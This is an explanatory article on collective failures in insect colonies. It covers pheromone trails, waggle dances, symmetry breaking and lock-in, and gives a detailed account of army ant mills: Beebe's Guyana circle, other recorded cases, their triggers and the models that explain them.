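# Collective failures in insect societies: ant mills, trail lock-in, split swarms and colony collapse

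## How do insect colonies coordinate, and what counts as a collective failure?

Ants, termites, honeybees and some wasps live in colonies that forage, build, defend themselves and move to new nests as groups. No member directs this work, not even the queen, who lays eggs but gives no orders. Each worker responds to what is directly around her, such as a smell on the ground or the movements of a nestmate, and the colony's behaviour emerges from many such responses affecting one another. This usually works well. Occasionally it goes badly wrong and produces a collective failure, such as a column of ants walking in a circle or a colony keeping to a long path after a shorter one has opened beside it.

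Earlier writers thought that insect colonies were coordinated by a commanding queen, or by a "spirit" or "soul" of the hive (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012, *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*). The modern account dates from the early 1980s, when Jean-Louis Deneubourg and Jacques Pasteels used mathematical models and simulations to show that simple rules and purely local information could be enough to coordinate a colony.

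### Trails and dances

Much of the laboratory work on ants uses the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. A worker that finds sugar syrup drinks her fill and walks home. On the way she stops now and then for a fraction of a second and touches the tip of her abdomen to the ground. Each touch leaves a spot of trail pheromone, a chemical that other ants follow. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, note that only successful foragers mark the ground, that they mark more for sweeter syrup, and that the trail lasts at least 40 to 60 minutes. Nestmates follow the trail out, and those that feed may add their own marks.

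Recruitment is any behaviour by which one insect brings nestmates to a place or task. In *L. niger*, the scout's part can end once she is back in the nest, because recruits follow the trail to the food. In some other species, she has to lead them there herself. Either way, she has no special authority. Jeanson and colleagues point out that when several scouts advertise different food sources at once, each scout has no more influence on the outcome than any other worker.

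A honeybee forager back from a good flower patch recruits other bees by performing a waggle dance on the comb. She runs in a straight line while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the run's duration gives the distance. A bee dances more circuits after a trip that yielded more energy for the effort, so the nearer of two equally rich patches gets more dancing and more recruits.

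Bees can ignore waggle dances, and those that already know a productive patch mostly do. Palmer, Samuelson and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging distance distributions reveal how honeybee waggle dance recruitment varies with landscape*, analysed 2,827 dances from 20 hives in south-east England. A model that included recruitment by dance fitted the data better for 15 hives, a model in which every bee searched for herself fitted better for four, and neither fitted the last one. How much a colony forages collectively seems to depend a good deal on where its hive is.

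A swarm that has left its old nest uses the same dance to choose a new one. Scouts dance for the cavities they have found, and other scouts go and look. The swarm prepares to fly once the scouts at one cavity reach a quorum, the number of insects at a site that triggers the next stage of a group decision. Most of the bees never visit a candidate site, and most of the others visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*.

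### A choice without a chooser

Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, tested how a group can pick the better of two options when hardly any member has seen both. They used six colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, a small ant that readily moves nest. They attached a radio tag half a millimetre across to every worker, destroyed each colony's nest and offered two replacements, one dark (which these ants prefer) and one bright. Automatic doors read the tags and kept any ant that had entered one nest out of the other, so no ant could compare the two.

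All three colonies whose new nests stood 45 centimetres apart moved into the dark one, as they did in control runs with free access to both. Across all six colonies, the median time before the ants began carrying nestmates was 38 minutes, whether or not access was restricted. These results fit a simple threshold rule in which each ant judges a nest against an internal standard, recruits nestmates to it if it passes and keeps searching if it does not. More ants accept the better nest, so it fills faster and reaches the quorum first.

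The evidence is limited because it comes from only six colonies. When the nests were far apart, only one to three ants per colony visited both even when they could, so the doors prevented few comparisons. Placing the nests 10 centimetres apart gave a stricter test but less clear results. Two of three colonies split between the nests when the doors prevented comparison, and all three split when access was free. The doors probably contributed to the splitting by delaying recruits, some of which wandered into the neighbouring nest. Still, colonies did no worse in either arrangement when individual ants could not compare the nests.

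### Feedback and symmetry breaking

In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. The standard example is an ant trail, where a few extra ants leave extra pheromone, which attracts more ants, which leave more pheromone.

In negative feedback, a change sets off effects that reduce it. For example, if ants crowd around a drop of honeydew (the sugary liquid that aphids excrete) until latecomers cannot reach it, the latecomers lay no trail and traffic stops growing. The same happens when a food source is running out. Bees also have a specific signal for negative feedback, the "stop signal", which a forager gives in the hive after being attacked at a feeding place. It cuts short the dances for that place.

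In symmetry breaking, a group settles on one of several equal options because positive feedback amplifies a chance difference between them. For example, a colony might find identical drops of syrup at the two ends of a forked path. If a few more ants happen to turn left in the first minutes, the left-hand trail gets stronger, and most of the colony may end up feeding on the left.

Grüter and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with six *L. niger* colonies, and varied the crowding by changing the number of feeding holes in each feeder. With 9 or 27 holes, many ants could feed at once, and the feeder that was ahead after five minutes was also the busier one over the full two hours in 11 of 12 trials. With a single hole in each feeder, ants that could not get a drink often walked over to the other side. This negative feedback cancelled the bias, and the ants spread themselves evenly between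 the feeders.

Even at its strongest, the bias was modest, with about 63% of the feeding ants at the food source that took the early lead. It also does not always appear. In *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016) gave 20 colonies of Pharaoh's ants pairs of identical sugar solutions. A clear favourite emerged in seven of 20 trials with weak solutions, nine with medium and four with strong. They suspect that ants respond to the proportional difference between two trails, and that one more mark hardly changes this difference when both trails are already heavily marked. Honeybees can use two equal food sources without this bias because their response to dances is closer to proportional to the signal.

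Group size can also affect how insects choose between food sources. In cockroach experiments that Jeanson and colleagues review, groups of 50 split evenly between two identical food sources, while in groups of 200 most cockroaches fed at the same one.

### What makes a failure collective

Amplification works as well on a bad option as on a good one. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues point out that self-organised systems, in which local interactions produce a large-scale pattern, need not be adaptive. Where they are adaptive in insects, natural selection has made them so.

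Forest tent caterpillars, which live in groups but not colonies, show how a group can fail to act on a preference that every member has. A caterpillar on its own strongly prefers nutritionally balanced food to unbalanced food. A group goes to whichever food it finds first and gets stuck there, because each caterpillar lays silk that the others follow, and the silk builds up too fast for the group to correct its choice.

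An outcome counts as a collective failure if it is bad for the group, the members were following rules that normally serve the group well, and the harm came from how they interacted.

- **A flood drowns a colony.** This is a disaster and no collective failure. The water would have killed each ant just as surely if she had been alone.
- **One ant loses the trail and never gets home.** This does not count either, because the colony loses almost nothing. Deneubourg and others have even argued that such errors pay, since a lost ant sometimes stumbles on better food.
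- **Army ants form an ant mill, a closed column in which they follow one another round and round.** This counts. Each ant is following the ants ahead, which is what she does on any ordinary day, and the column leads nowhere only because the ants ahead are doing the same.
- **Poison alone kills a hive.** This does not count, for the same reason as the flood. If the poison killed only some of the bees and the response of the rest then brought the colony down, the verdict would change.

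The condition about interaction is the hardest of the three to check. Jeanson and colleagues simulated 26 cockroaches choosing between two shelters, one of them ten times as attractive as the other. Nearly all the animals gathered under the more attractive shelter, whether or not they could influence each other. Uneven crowding therefore doesn't prove that there was feedback between the animals. Researchers have to offer identical options, or test the animals singly as well as in groups, before they can attribute a bad choice to interaction.

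### Failure by what standard?

Saying that a colony did badly also requires a standard of comparison, such as whether it survived, how much food it took in, or whether it got the best option available. The same event can be a failure by one standard but not by another.

In a well-known experiment by Beckers and colleagues, *L. niger* colonies that had built up a trail to a poor feeder failed to switch when a richer one appeared. This is clearly a failure if the standard is choosing the best option, but only a partial failure if the standard is food intake, since the ants were still bringing home sugar. It did not threaten the colonies' survival, because the laboratory fed them.

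Behaviour that looks like a collective failure may do a colony little harm. Grüter and colleagues let colonies settle on a feeder with nine holes, then added one with 27 holes and the same syrup. The ants mostly stayed at the old feeder. The new one was designed to be better, but the old one already had room for about 70 ants at a time, so the ants probably lost little by staying. Symmetry breaking, in which a colony concentrates on one of two equally good food sources, may help the colony hold that source against competitors, though this behaviour looks wasteful.

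In *Beyond collective intelligence*, which is mainly about human groups, Galesic, Barkoczi and colleagues (2023) warn that the best solution is often hard or impossible to define because real groups face many problems at once. That is a reason to name the standard each time we call an outcome a failure. The word still applies to ants that walk in a circle until they die, because they have failed by any standard that counts dead workers as a loss.

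A rule that sometimes leads to collective failure can still be a good one. Following a nestmate's trail is normally sensible because the nestmate shares the follower's interests, trails fade, so one that an ant can still detect is fairly fresh, and ants mark good targets more heavily than bad ones, as *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* explains. An ant that checked everything herself would spend longer in the open, at risk from predators and drying out.

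Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain this in evolutionary terms in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. Natural selection tends to produce rules that work well in the situations an animal usually meets, but the same rules can look irrational in situations it seldom or never meets, such as many laboratory set-ups. This kind of explanation can be overused, because one can invent a past environment in which the rule behind almost any mistake worked well. They acknowledge this and ask that such explanations yield testable predictions.

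A model of group choice gives a more specific reason to expect good rules to fail sometimes. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled a group choosing among several options, one slightly better than the rest. With weak feedback the group split almost evenly. In one case, 36% of its members went to the best of three options and 32% to each of the others. With strong feedback the group committed firmly, but sometimes to a worse option that had gained an early lead. It chose best when feedback was near the strength at which settling on a worse option first becomes possible. That strength changed with the number of options, so a group tuned for two options is badly tuned for four. If real colonies resemble the model, a colony that never settled on a worse option would probably decide poorly the rest of the time.

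### The cases

Five kinds of collective failure are documented well enough to examine closely. In an ant mill, army ants separated from the rest of their column walk in a circle, sometimes until they die. In lock-in, a colony keeps using a food source or path after a better one becomes available. In a deadlock, ants carrying an object together pull in incompatible directions with similar strength, and the object stops moving. In a split swarm, honeybee scouts fail to agree on a home, and the swarm may stall or try to leave in two directions. In colony collapse, younger bees leave the hive to replace lost foragers, and because these younger bees die sooner, the losses can lead to further losses.

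## What happens in an ant mill?

Army ants hunt in large groups, follow one another along pheromone trails and often move their nest. They rest in a bivouac, a temporary nest that workers of some species form by linking their bodies. Workers of many species are completely blind and navigate by smell, as Discover Wildlife explains in a popular account of ant mills. An army ant that loses the trail therefore has little to guide her except other ants.

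The early record of ant mills consists largely of three cases, two that naturalists found outdoors and one in captivity. Many popular claims about mills go back to the two outdoor cases.

### Beebe's circle

The American naturalist William Beebe described the most famous mill in *Edge of the Jungle* (1921). It formed around the buildings of a field laboratory in British Guiana, now Guyana. The ants were probably *Eciton burchellii*, since Beebe uses that name (spelled *burchelli*) for the army ants he had studied at the same spot 18 months earlier.

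Beebe's party had already broken up the colony's bivouac beside the outhouse and killed about three-quarters of the ants with chemicals. Late that afternoon the survivors still raided a small wasp nest. That night, by lantern light, Beebe saw them wandering with no apparent direction.

At six the next morning, Beebe found a broad column of ants moving quickly past the laboratory steps. He traced it back to the outhouse, then followed it the other way, down to the river sand, through thick undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light jungle to the outhouse again. The two ends met on a fallen log a few feet from where the bivouac had been. He checked several times before he believed that the column formed a loop.

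The circle measured 1,200 feet (366 metres) round, and in many places the column was six ants wide. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, and many had food, including larvae from the wasp nest. Beetles and flies that live among army ants were travelling with them. Rettenmeyer (1961), in *Arthropods Associated with Neotropical Army Ants*, used similar signs, such as steady one-way traffic that included guest insects like these, to recognise a colony move in another species. Beebe's ants had probably set out for a new nest and run into their own trail.

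The circle could well have contained most of the ants that survived the poisoning. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16* puts an *E. burchellii* bivouac at 150,000 to 700,000 workers, so the poisoning would have left between 37,500 and 175,000. A circle of this length would hold about 110,000 ants if they walked two centimetres apart in six lines, though that estimate is generous because the column was not six wide everywhere.

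Heavy rain at noon thinned the column for an hour until it almost disappeared, but it re-formed when the sun came out, and the ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and the column was moving more slowly. It dwindled to a thin single line. Then one weak ant strayed off along the beach, and others followed her instead of the trail to the outhouse. What remained of the column moved slowly away into the jungle, and Beebe never learned what became of the ants.

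This is good evidence that a long column can close on itself and keep moving for at least a day, but much weaker evidence about what healthy colonies do. The chemicals that killed their nestmates may also have harmed the survivors, or left residues that masked scents near the old nest.

Beebe also miscalculated the time ants took to complete a lap, and popular accounts still repeat his mistake. He timed the loaded ants at 2 to 2.75 inches a second and concluded that each would take about two and a half hours to get round. At those speeds, the 1,200-foot lap would take from just under an hour and a half to two hours.

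His guess that each ant made perhaps 15 laps fits the shorter lap time better. At the speeds he measured, 15 laps would take 22 to 30 hours, which is about right for a column he first saw at six one morning and which was still moving the next. At two and a half hours a lap, they would take 37.5 hours. An ant that completed 15 laps would have walked about five and a half kilometres.

### The mill on Barro Colorado Island

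The second outdoor case comes from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, described a mill of *Eciton praedator*, now called *Labidus praedator*, and compared it with an earlier laboratory mill, the circular trails of processionary caterpillars and the milling of schooling fish. The case was not strictly unique, since Beebe's ants had also circled outdoors, but Schneirla had been publishing on army ants since 1933 and made them his life's work. If he thought an outdoor mill remarkable, he probably did not see them often.

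Citing this paper, a biologist quoted by the New Statesman says mills begin when something disturbs the ants' pheromone communication and a group of foragers loses contact with the main column of a raid. Beebe's mill started differently, with most of the ants carrying young rather than hunting.

Rettenmeyer watched the same species on the same island in 1956, and his description of its normal raids helps show how a trail might close. A raid advances as a swarm, usually no more than four metres wide at the front, with columns of ants running back from it. The swarm rarely keeps to one course for long. One changed direction four times in 75 minutes, and another reversed and went back over much of the ground it had just searched. Ants carrying prey in neighbouring columns often walked in opposite directions because they were taking their prey down different holes.

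Parts of an *E. burchellii* swarm may also circle back over ground they raided a few minutes earlier. So in both species that milled outdoors, raiding ants regularly cross their own recent tracks, and they nearly always carry on with the raid.

### Wheeler's captive ants

The laboratory ant mill described by William Morton Wheeler, an American entomologist, is probably older than Beebe's, though Beebe often gets the credit for first describing one. Wheeler's ants were *Eciton schmitti*, which AntCat (2012), an online catalogue of ant names, treats as the same species as *Neivamyrmex nigrescens*.

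Wheeler was keeping these ants in Austin, Texas, by 1900, about two decades before Beebe's book. *The Female Of Eciton Sumichrasti Norton* (Wheeler 1900) included notes on the habits of Texan army ants but misidentified the species. *The Males of Some Texan Ecitons* (Wheeler and Long 1901) corrected the name to *E. schmitti* after another specialist, Carlo Emery, examined the specimens. Wheeler was therefore already studying the species that Schneirla later discussed. This does not quite settle the order, because Wheeler could have kept the same species again later.

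Wheeler and Long also describe how these ants behaved in captivity. In October 1900 Wheeler and two companions collected a large part of a colony near Austin. It lived first in a glass jar, then in an artificial nest of earth under glass, on a platform surrounded by a moat. The ants hung in a cluster all morning, woke between one and two in the afternoon and were busiest between five and seven. Workers filed up the sides of the jar. After the move to the artificial nest, they came out towards evening and walked in files about the platform.

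The confined colony clustered again every night, and the workers kept up this daily rhythm for some weeks, so confinement evidently does not make army ants circle without stopping. It may still make a mill more likely, because ants that keep to the edge must eventually come back to where they started, which could close the trail into a loop.

Later researchers have produced mills in the laboratory on purpose. According to the biologist in the New Statesman, the ants first move about in disorder, then collectively settle on one direction, which differs from case to case, and form a circle. These experiments confirm that the behaviour is repeatable, but they don't measure how often it happens in a forest, where the ants have no walls around them and can usually find their way back to the colony.

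### What sets a mill off?

Heavy rain is a plausible cause. It can wash over a trail and scatter the ants, and Rettenmeyer reports that it stopped all raiding by *L. praedator*. He found this species' swarm raids at least twice as often in the rainy season as in the dry season, so many of its columns must get caught in downpours.

Yet in the cases where observers watched rain fall on a column, no new circle formed. Beebe's ants were already circling when the rain came, and it nearly broke up the circle. Rettenmeyer saw a shower interrupt a column of *L. praedator* that was apparently moving nest. He saw no ants for three minutes, but when the shower stopped, the column continued along its route.

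The same column had already stopped once that morning, after a break in the traffic somewhere underground, but started again five minutes later. Towards eleven o'clock bright sunlight fell on part of the trail. Perhaps a hundred workers walked into the light, turned round and ran back towards the old bivouac, and the move stopped for the day.

*Eciton mexicanum*, a shy species that travels mostly under leaves, was even easier to disturb. A drop of saliva three millimetres across split one of its raid columns in two. The ants ran away from the drop in both directions but soon carried on, hesitating at the wet spot. When Rettenmeyer picked ants out of a column that was moving to a new nest, the rest often stopped and ran back the way they had come.

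Trails are often interrupted, and the ants then wait, go back or start again. In all these examples, they could still reach a nest by the trail. Beebe's ants had lost their nest, and foragers cut off from a raid cannot easily get back to theirs. Separation from a working nest fits both outdoor mills better than rain does, although rain could plausibly separate foragers from it. Two cases are too few to be sure, particularly since people had poisoned the ants in one of them.

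### Do the ants always die?

An ant mill can break up before all the ants die. Like many popular accounts, Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) states that nothing can break the cycle and that the ants march until they die of exhaustion. But it also describes Beebe's mill, which broke up when a stray ant led the others out after at least a day of walking.

Some mills may well end in the death of every ant. The biologist in the New Statesman writes that separated workers run in a dense circle until all of them have died from exhaustion, citing Schneirla's posthumous 1971 book. This supports the claim that mills sometimes end this way, but not that they always do, because one mill that ended differently is enough to refute that.

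Exhaustion is also hard to establish. Beebe saw ants slow down, drop their loads and grow fewer, but he did not count bodies. Some of the missing ants may have died, and others may have stopped or left without his noticing.

Army ants can also die quickly in captivity without forming a mill. Rettenmeyer kept a queen of *Eciton dulcius* in the laboratory with fewer than 200 workers. The queen lived for five and a half days, and all but two of the workers died before she did. In a sample of *E. vagans*, the queen and all the workers were dead after three days. But nearly 3,000 *E. dulcius* workers from another colony were still alive after about 13 days in the laboratory without their queen.

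These comparisons were uncontrolled, and the groups differed in more than size. They still show why a ring of dead ants does not prove that the walking killed them. Many might have died anyway from lack of food or water, or from being cut off from the colony. Separating these causes would require comparing, under the same conditions, a circling group with an equally isolated group that had not formed a circle.

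### How common are mills, and how much of a colony do they catch?

Three early cases and later laboratory mills show that mills happen, but not how often. Rettenmeyer's fieldwork offers a rough check on their frequency. On Barro Colorado Island in 1956, he found 28 night-time raid columns of *E. mexicanum* and 17 swarm raids of *L. praedator*, and his description of these 45 raids includes no mill.

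Seeing no mills in 45 raids is only weak evidence that they are rare. If an event does not occur in *n* independent observations, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which for 45 raids is one in 15. The true rate is probably much lower, since a specialist would hardly have found mills remarkable if they were that common, but one season's observations cannot show how much lower. The 45 raids were also not fully independent, because some of the columns came from the same colony. Much of the traffic ran under leaves or underground, where an observer could miss a mill.

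No early case involved an entire healthy colony. Beebe's mill may have held most of the surviving workers, but people had already destroyed the bivouac and killed three-quarters of the colony. The Schneirla paper is the usual source for the other pattern, in which a group of foragers gets separated from the main column.

Discover Wildlife describes such a group as "many hundreds" of ants. For *E. burchellii*, even 900 workers would be only 0.6% of a colony at the bottom of the size range and about 0.1% of one at the top. Even if every ant in a mill of that size died, the colony could remain almost as strong as before.

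## Why does the circle form and persist?

For an ant mill to form and persist, a trail has to close on itself, the ants on it have to end up running in the same direction, and they have to keep circling. Popular accounts tend to conflate these three steps. Schneirla discussed the probable start of the Barro Colorado mill separately from its persistence. The distinction still matters because the best-known model of a mill explains the shared direction but assumes the closed trail.

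### How does a trail close?

The entomologist Sanford Porter gives the simplest explanation in HuffPost's *Ant Mill Makes Swarming Creatures Commit Mass Suicide*. Each ant follows the scent of the ant ahead, so if the leader loops round and starts following another member of the group, no ant is leading any more. Something like this must happen, but it can't fully explain the circle, because raiding army ants cross their own recent tracks all the time and seldom get stuck.

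Army ants are more likely to form a circle when they are confined. Couzin and Franks (2003), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, write that the ants tend to mill when a moderate number of them lose contact with the colony in a confined area. They say this happens in the laboratory and, during exceptionally severe rainstorms, outdoors. A hundred ants on a flat surface can be enough, according to Science Frontiers' *Army ants* (1989).

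A simulation without walls suggests a more general reason. Rauch, Millonas and Chialvo (1995), in *Pattern Formation and Functionality in Swarm Models*, scattered simulated ants over a grid with no nest or food. At each step an ant left a little pheromone and moved to a neighbouring square, favouring squares with more scent. It also tended to keep going straight, and other things being equal, a step straight ahead was 50 times as likely as a U-turn.

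A branching network of trails appeared within about 500 steps. Branches then began to vanish, because whenever traffic on one happened to drop, its scent faded and traffic dropped further. In every setting that allowed trails to form, the one that survived was a loop. Rauch and colleagues attributed this to the instability of loose ends, which a loop doesn't have. An ant that reaches the end of a trail tends to carry straight on, and nothing brings her back, so the end gets little fresh scent and the trail shortens.

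A large caveat is that the simulation joined opposite edges of the grid, so an ant leaving on the right came back on the left. Most of the loops were nearly straight lines that ran off one edge and rejoined themselves at the other, which can't happen on real ground. The point about loose ends doesn't depend on joined edges, though, and it fits the outdoor mills. An ordinary trail has a nest at one end and food or a raid front at the other, and ants turn round at both. Without a nest or prey, a trail has loose ends unless it forms a loop.

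The trail also has to bend enough to meet itself. In *Spontaneous trail formation in populations of auto-chemotactic walkers*, Mokhtari, Patterson and Höfling (2021) found that this depends on how strongly the ants respond to pheromone. Their simulated ants walked at about the speed of *L. niger* and dropped a spot of pheromone every ten centimetres. Each spot turned passing ants towards the heading of the ant that left it. With a weak response and few ants, the population stayed scattered. With a moderate response, the ants gathered on long, fairly straight trails. When the response was strong and the ants were numerous, they could follow kinks and tight curves, and some got trapped in rotating clusters.

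In this model, the ants most at risk are strong followers in a dense crowd, which describes army ants well. The simulated spots indicated a direction, which real army ant trails probably don't. But trails also formed in preliminary runs where the spots marked a line without a direction, so this difference may not matter much.

A loop can also close because two groups of ants chase each other. Malíčková, Yates and Boďová (2015), in *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones*, simulated 150 ants on an open plane, with food 15 centimetres from the nest. Ants looking for food lay pheromone A and follow pheromone B, while ants looking for the nest do the reverse. This normally works because each group marks the route the other needs. But a searching ant may follow the fresh trail of a homing ant just ahead of her while a homing ant follows the fresh trail of a searcher, and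 together they go round in a circle.

These mills formed mostly beside the food. Pheromone B, which marks the way to the food, spread through the simulated ground five times as fast as A. Its peak near the food was therefore shallow, and the fresh traces of passing ants could easily mask it. In one run, a cluster was circling at 750 seconds, included most of the ants on the trail by 770, and broke up at about 778. The ants then found the food at almost the same time. Random turns or fading scent can break such a mill.

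This loop closes on open ground, without walls or joined edges. It needs some ants that are hunting and others that are carrying prey, which fits foragers cut off from a raid, since they would include both. It fits Beebe's column less well, because most of those ants were carrying young in the same direction. For them one scent would be enough. Malíčková and colleagues point out that ants which lay and follow the same pheromone could build up a peak of scent as they walk and mill around it until it faded. The scent has to fade in their model, because an ant stops marking 80 seconds after she last left the nest or reached food. An army ant that kept marking would not have this limit.

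### How do the ants come to run the same way?

Iain Couzin and Nigel Franks built their model to explain how *E. burchellii* keeps traffic moving on crowded raid columns. They took its speeds and distances from film of 226 ants in Panama. Each simulated ant is eight millimetres long and runs at 13 centimetres a second when her path is clear. Fifty times a second she goes through the same routine:

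1. She checks for other ants, which she can detect within four millimetres of her centre on any side, or within 12 millimetres in a wedge ahead of her. For a nearly blind ant, the wedge represents the reach of her antennae or her close-range sense of smell.
2. If she detects another ant, she turns away from it and slows down. Avoiding collisions takes priority over following the trail.
3. If she detects none, she compares the pheromone at the tips of her two antennae, just under six millimetres apart, and turns towards the stronger side.
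4. She makes a small random error in her heading and moves forward.

The response to pheromone levels off as the antennae saturate. If *C* is the concentration at an antenna and *C*max the concentration that saturates it completely, the stimulus is

*S* = (2/π) × arctan(100 *C*/*C*max).

The stimulus reaches half its maximum at only 1% of *C*max. In the middle of a very strong trail, both antennae therefore detect almost the same stimulus, and the ant has little difference between them to steer by.

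Couzin and Franks first tested single ants on a straight trail. The ants followed the trail furthest when its scent was of medium strength and they turned towards it at an intermediate rate. An ant that turns too slowly can join a trail only at a shallow angle, while one that turns too fast tends to end up facing across the trail, with equal scent at both antennae, and may then walk off it.

The next simulation starts with 50 ants on a 50-centimetre stretch of trail, each facing one way or the other at random. In the run illustrated in the paper, the ants had settled on one direction after 3,000 steps (one minute of simulated time).

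Head-on meetings produce this result. If 50 ants start out facing at random, a 25–25 split comes up only about one time in nine, so one direction nearly always starts with a majority. Both ants in a meeting turn away, so the rule itself favours neither direction. But if 28 ants run clockwise and 22 anticlockwise, each anticlockwise ant has 28 oncoming ants to get past and each clockwise ant only 22, so ants in the minority turn round more often. At 40 against 10, a minority ant faces four times as many oncoming ants as a majority ant. This process is called symmetry breaking, and the direction that wins depends on chance.

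The process works best when ants turn away from one another at an intermediate rate. Two ants running at each other at full speed would cover the 12 millimetres between them in about a twentieth of a second. At a low turning rate of 400 degrees a second, an ant turns less than 20 degrees in that time. It therefore takes several collisions to turn around, and the resulting slowdown jams the trail. At very high rates, ants turn so sharply at each encounter that their directions never line up. According to The New York Times (2007) account of Couzin's work, ants that turned away too quickly also lost the scent.

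The angle of the wedge matters in a similar way. Ants with a narrow wedge don't notice others in front of them, while ants with a wide one keep dodging others they would not have hit. The illustrated run used a wedge of 90 degrees and a turning rate of 1,000 degrees a second.

Couzin and Franks built the circle into their simulation. They laid the scent trail in advance and joined its two ends, so that an ant running off one end came back on at the other. Ryan (2015), in *A Model for Collective Dynamics in Ant Raids*, objects to models that impose a scent gradient or a preferred direction at the outset instead of letting the ants produce it. Setting up the trail in advance is reasonable for a study of traffic, but it means the simulation doesn't show how a circular mill forms, although the biologist quoted by the New Statesman credits it with doing so.

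The model also fits small mills better than large ones. Ants on a loop of half a metre can settle on one direction in a minute. On a loop hundreds of metres long, ants on different stretches might settle on opposite directions and collide where they met. Beebe's ants probably never had this problem, because if they had set out together for a new nest, they were already running the same way when the trail closed.

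Settling on one direction is useful to army ants under normal conditions. When they first leave the nest, they lay trails in several directions, and within about 15 minutes the swarm commits to one, according to Schneirla's observations, cited in Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet's *A one-dimensional model of trail propagation by army ants* (1995). Couzin and Franks think the one-way running in a mill probably reflects the same ability.

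### Why do they keep going?

In 1991, Nigel Franks and three colleagues used mills to measure how an army ant's speed depends on scent. They wanted to test a model of self-organised swarm raids in *E. burchellii* that Deneubourg, Franks and others had published two years earlier. Mills are convenient for this measurement because the ants run over the same trail repeatedly. According to the abstract on SciSpace, running speed was a sigmoid function of the strength of the trail pheromone. On such an S-shaped curve, extra scent speeds the ants up sharply over a middle range but makes little difference when the trail is very weak or already strong.

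This could give a mill a second positive feedback, on top of the basic one in which ants follow the trail and mark it as they go. A stronger trail makes the ants run faster, faster ants pass each point more often, and each pass adds scent. For a loop of length *L* with *N* ants on it, the strength of the scent *c* would change at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = *qNv*(*c*)/*L* − *γc*,

where *v*(*c*) is the ants' speed at that strength, *q* is the pheromone an ant lays per centimetre and *γ* is the rate at which it evaporates. If *v*(*c*) rises steeply enough, gains and losses can balance at two stable levels, one with a strong trail and fast ants, the other with a weak trail and slow ants. As ants drop out, *N* falls, and below some number the strong state no longer exists. A mill should then decline gradually for a time and fade quickly after that. Beebe's column did slow down and thin out before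 it broke up, but tired ants would have done the same.

The second feedback depends on how the ants mark the ground. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet assume that an ant secretes pheromone at a constant rate over time. In that case, a faster ant passes each point more often but leaves less pheromone there on each pass, and the two effects cancel exactly. The trail would still last while enough ants stayed on it, but moving faster would not strengthen it.

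The 1991 experiments also help explain why a mill doesn't correct itself. In a raid, outbound and inbound ants both lay pheromone, and the position of the prey affects the inbound traffic, so the trail constantly picks up new information about where the food is. Franks and his colleagues could make *E. burchellii* raid in a pattern more typical of other species by rearranging the prey. In a mill, the ants respond to scent they laid on earlier laps, which contains no information about food or a nest.

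Individual ants may well leave a mill often. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet cite an estimate that an ant loses her trail about once a minute. At that rate, one of Beebe's loaded ants would have lost it roughly a hundred times on every lap. But a lost ant does not get far, because she runs in short bursts and often turns back. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet assume that she reverses direction 15 to 30 times a minute. At the speeds they give, after one minute she would typically be within about a metre of where she lost the trail. They also assume, on admittedly little evidence, that lost ants find a trail again at a rate similar to the rate at which ants lose one.

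Army ants may stray less than this estimate implies. They weave very little as they run, which Couzin and Franks take as a sign that the ants make few errors in detecting scent gradients.

An ant that strays from the circle lays some scent of her own, which other ants could follow out. Her trail can hardly compete while thousands of ants are renewing the old one, but it can once only a thin column remains. This may be why one stray ant was enough to end Beebe's mill on the second day but not on the first.

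Circling may resume even after the ants scatter. Rauch and colleagues let a stable trail form, made their simulated ants wander at random for a while, and then let them respond to scent again. The old trail returned almost unchanged after interruptions of up to about twice the pheromone's decay time, even when 90% of the pattern had gone, because faint traces were enough for positive feedback to rebuild the rest. Something similar may explain how Beebe's column re-formed after an hour of heavy rain, but the rain may have removed the scent, and some of the ants may have sheltered beside the trail.

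### What cue is missing?

Army ants on a raid seem to know which way they are going. Couzin and Franks, citing an earlier book on army ants and Couzin's unpublished observations, report that an ant made to turn around on a raid trail quickly turns back, whether she was heading out or going home. They add that she doesn't need to touch other ants to do this. It is puzzling, then, that ants in a mill give way to whichever direction has the majority.

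Army ant trails probably don't indicate which way the nest lies. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet describe them as having no orientation, and cite Schneirla's guess that ants work out the direction of the nest from contacts with others on the trail. That could work on a raid, where an ant carrying prey is usually on her way home, but it would fail in a mill, where none of the ants has recently come from a nest. Contact can't be the only cue, though, if ants on a raid correct their direction without it.

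Couzin and Franks gave half of their simulated ants a preference for heading towards the nest and the other half a preference for heading away from it. Traffic flowed best when the ants weighted this preference and local conditions equally. When outbound ants also turned aside more sharply than returning ones, three lanes formed, with returning ants in the middle and outbound ants on both sides. The film from Panama showed the same three lanes, and in 113 filmed collisions the returning ants turned less than the outbound ones.

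Nobody has reported stable two-way traffic in a mill, so milling ants behave like the simulated ants without a preference. If the ants that had been hunting still wanted to go out and those with prey still wanted to go home, we would expect at least some lasting traffic in both directions. Most likely, they have lost their sense of direction altogether.

It is harder to say exactly what the ants have lost. In his model, Ryan assumes that ants with food head straight for the nest, based on evidence that ants can recognise landmarks or keep track of their position as they walk. An ant that knew where its nest was would have a reason to leave the circle. But blind ants cannot see landmarks, and an ant carried to a laboratory dish has no usable record of its route. In Beebe's case, even knowing the way back might not have helped, because the column passed within a few feet of the old bivouac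 site on every lap and there was no nest there.

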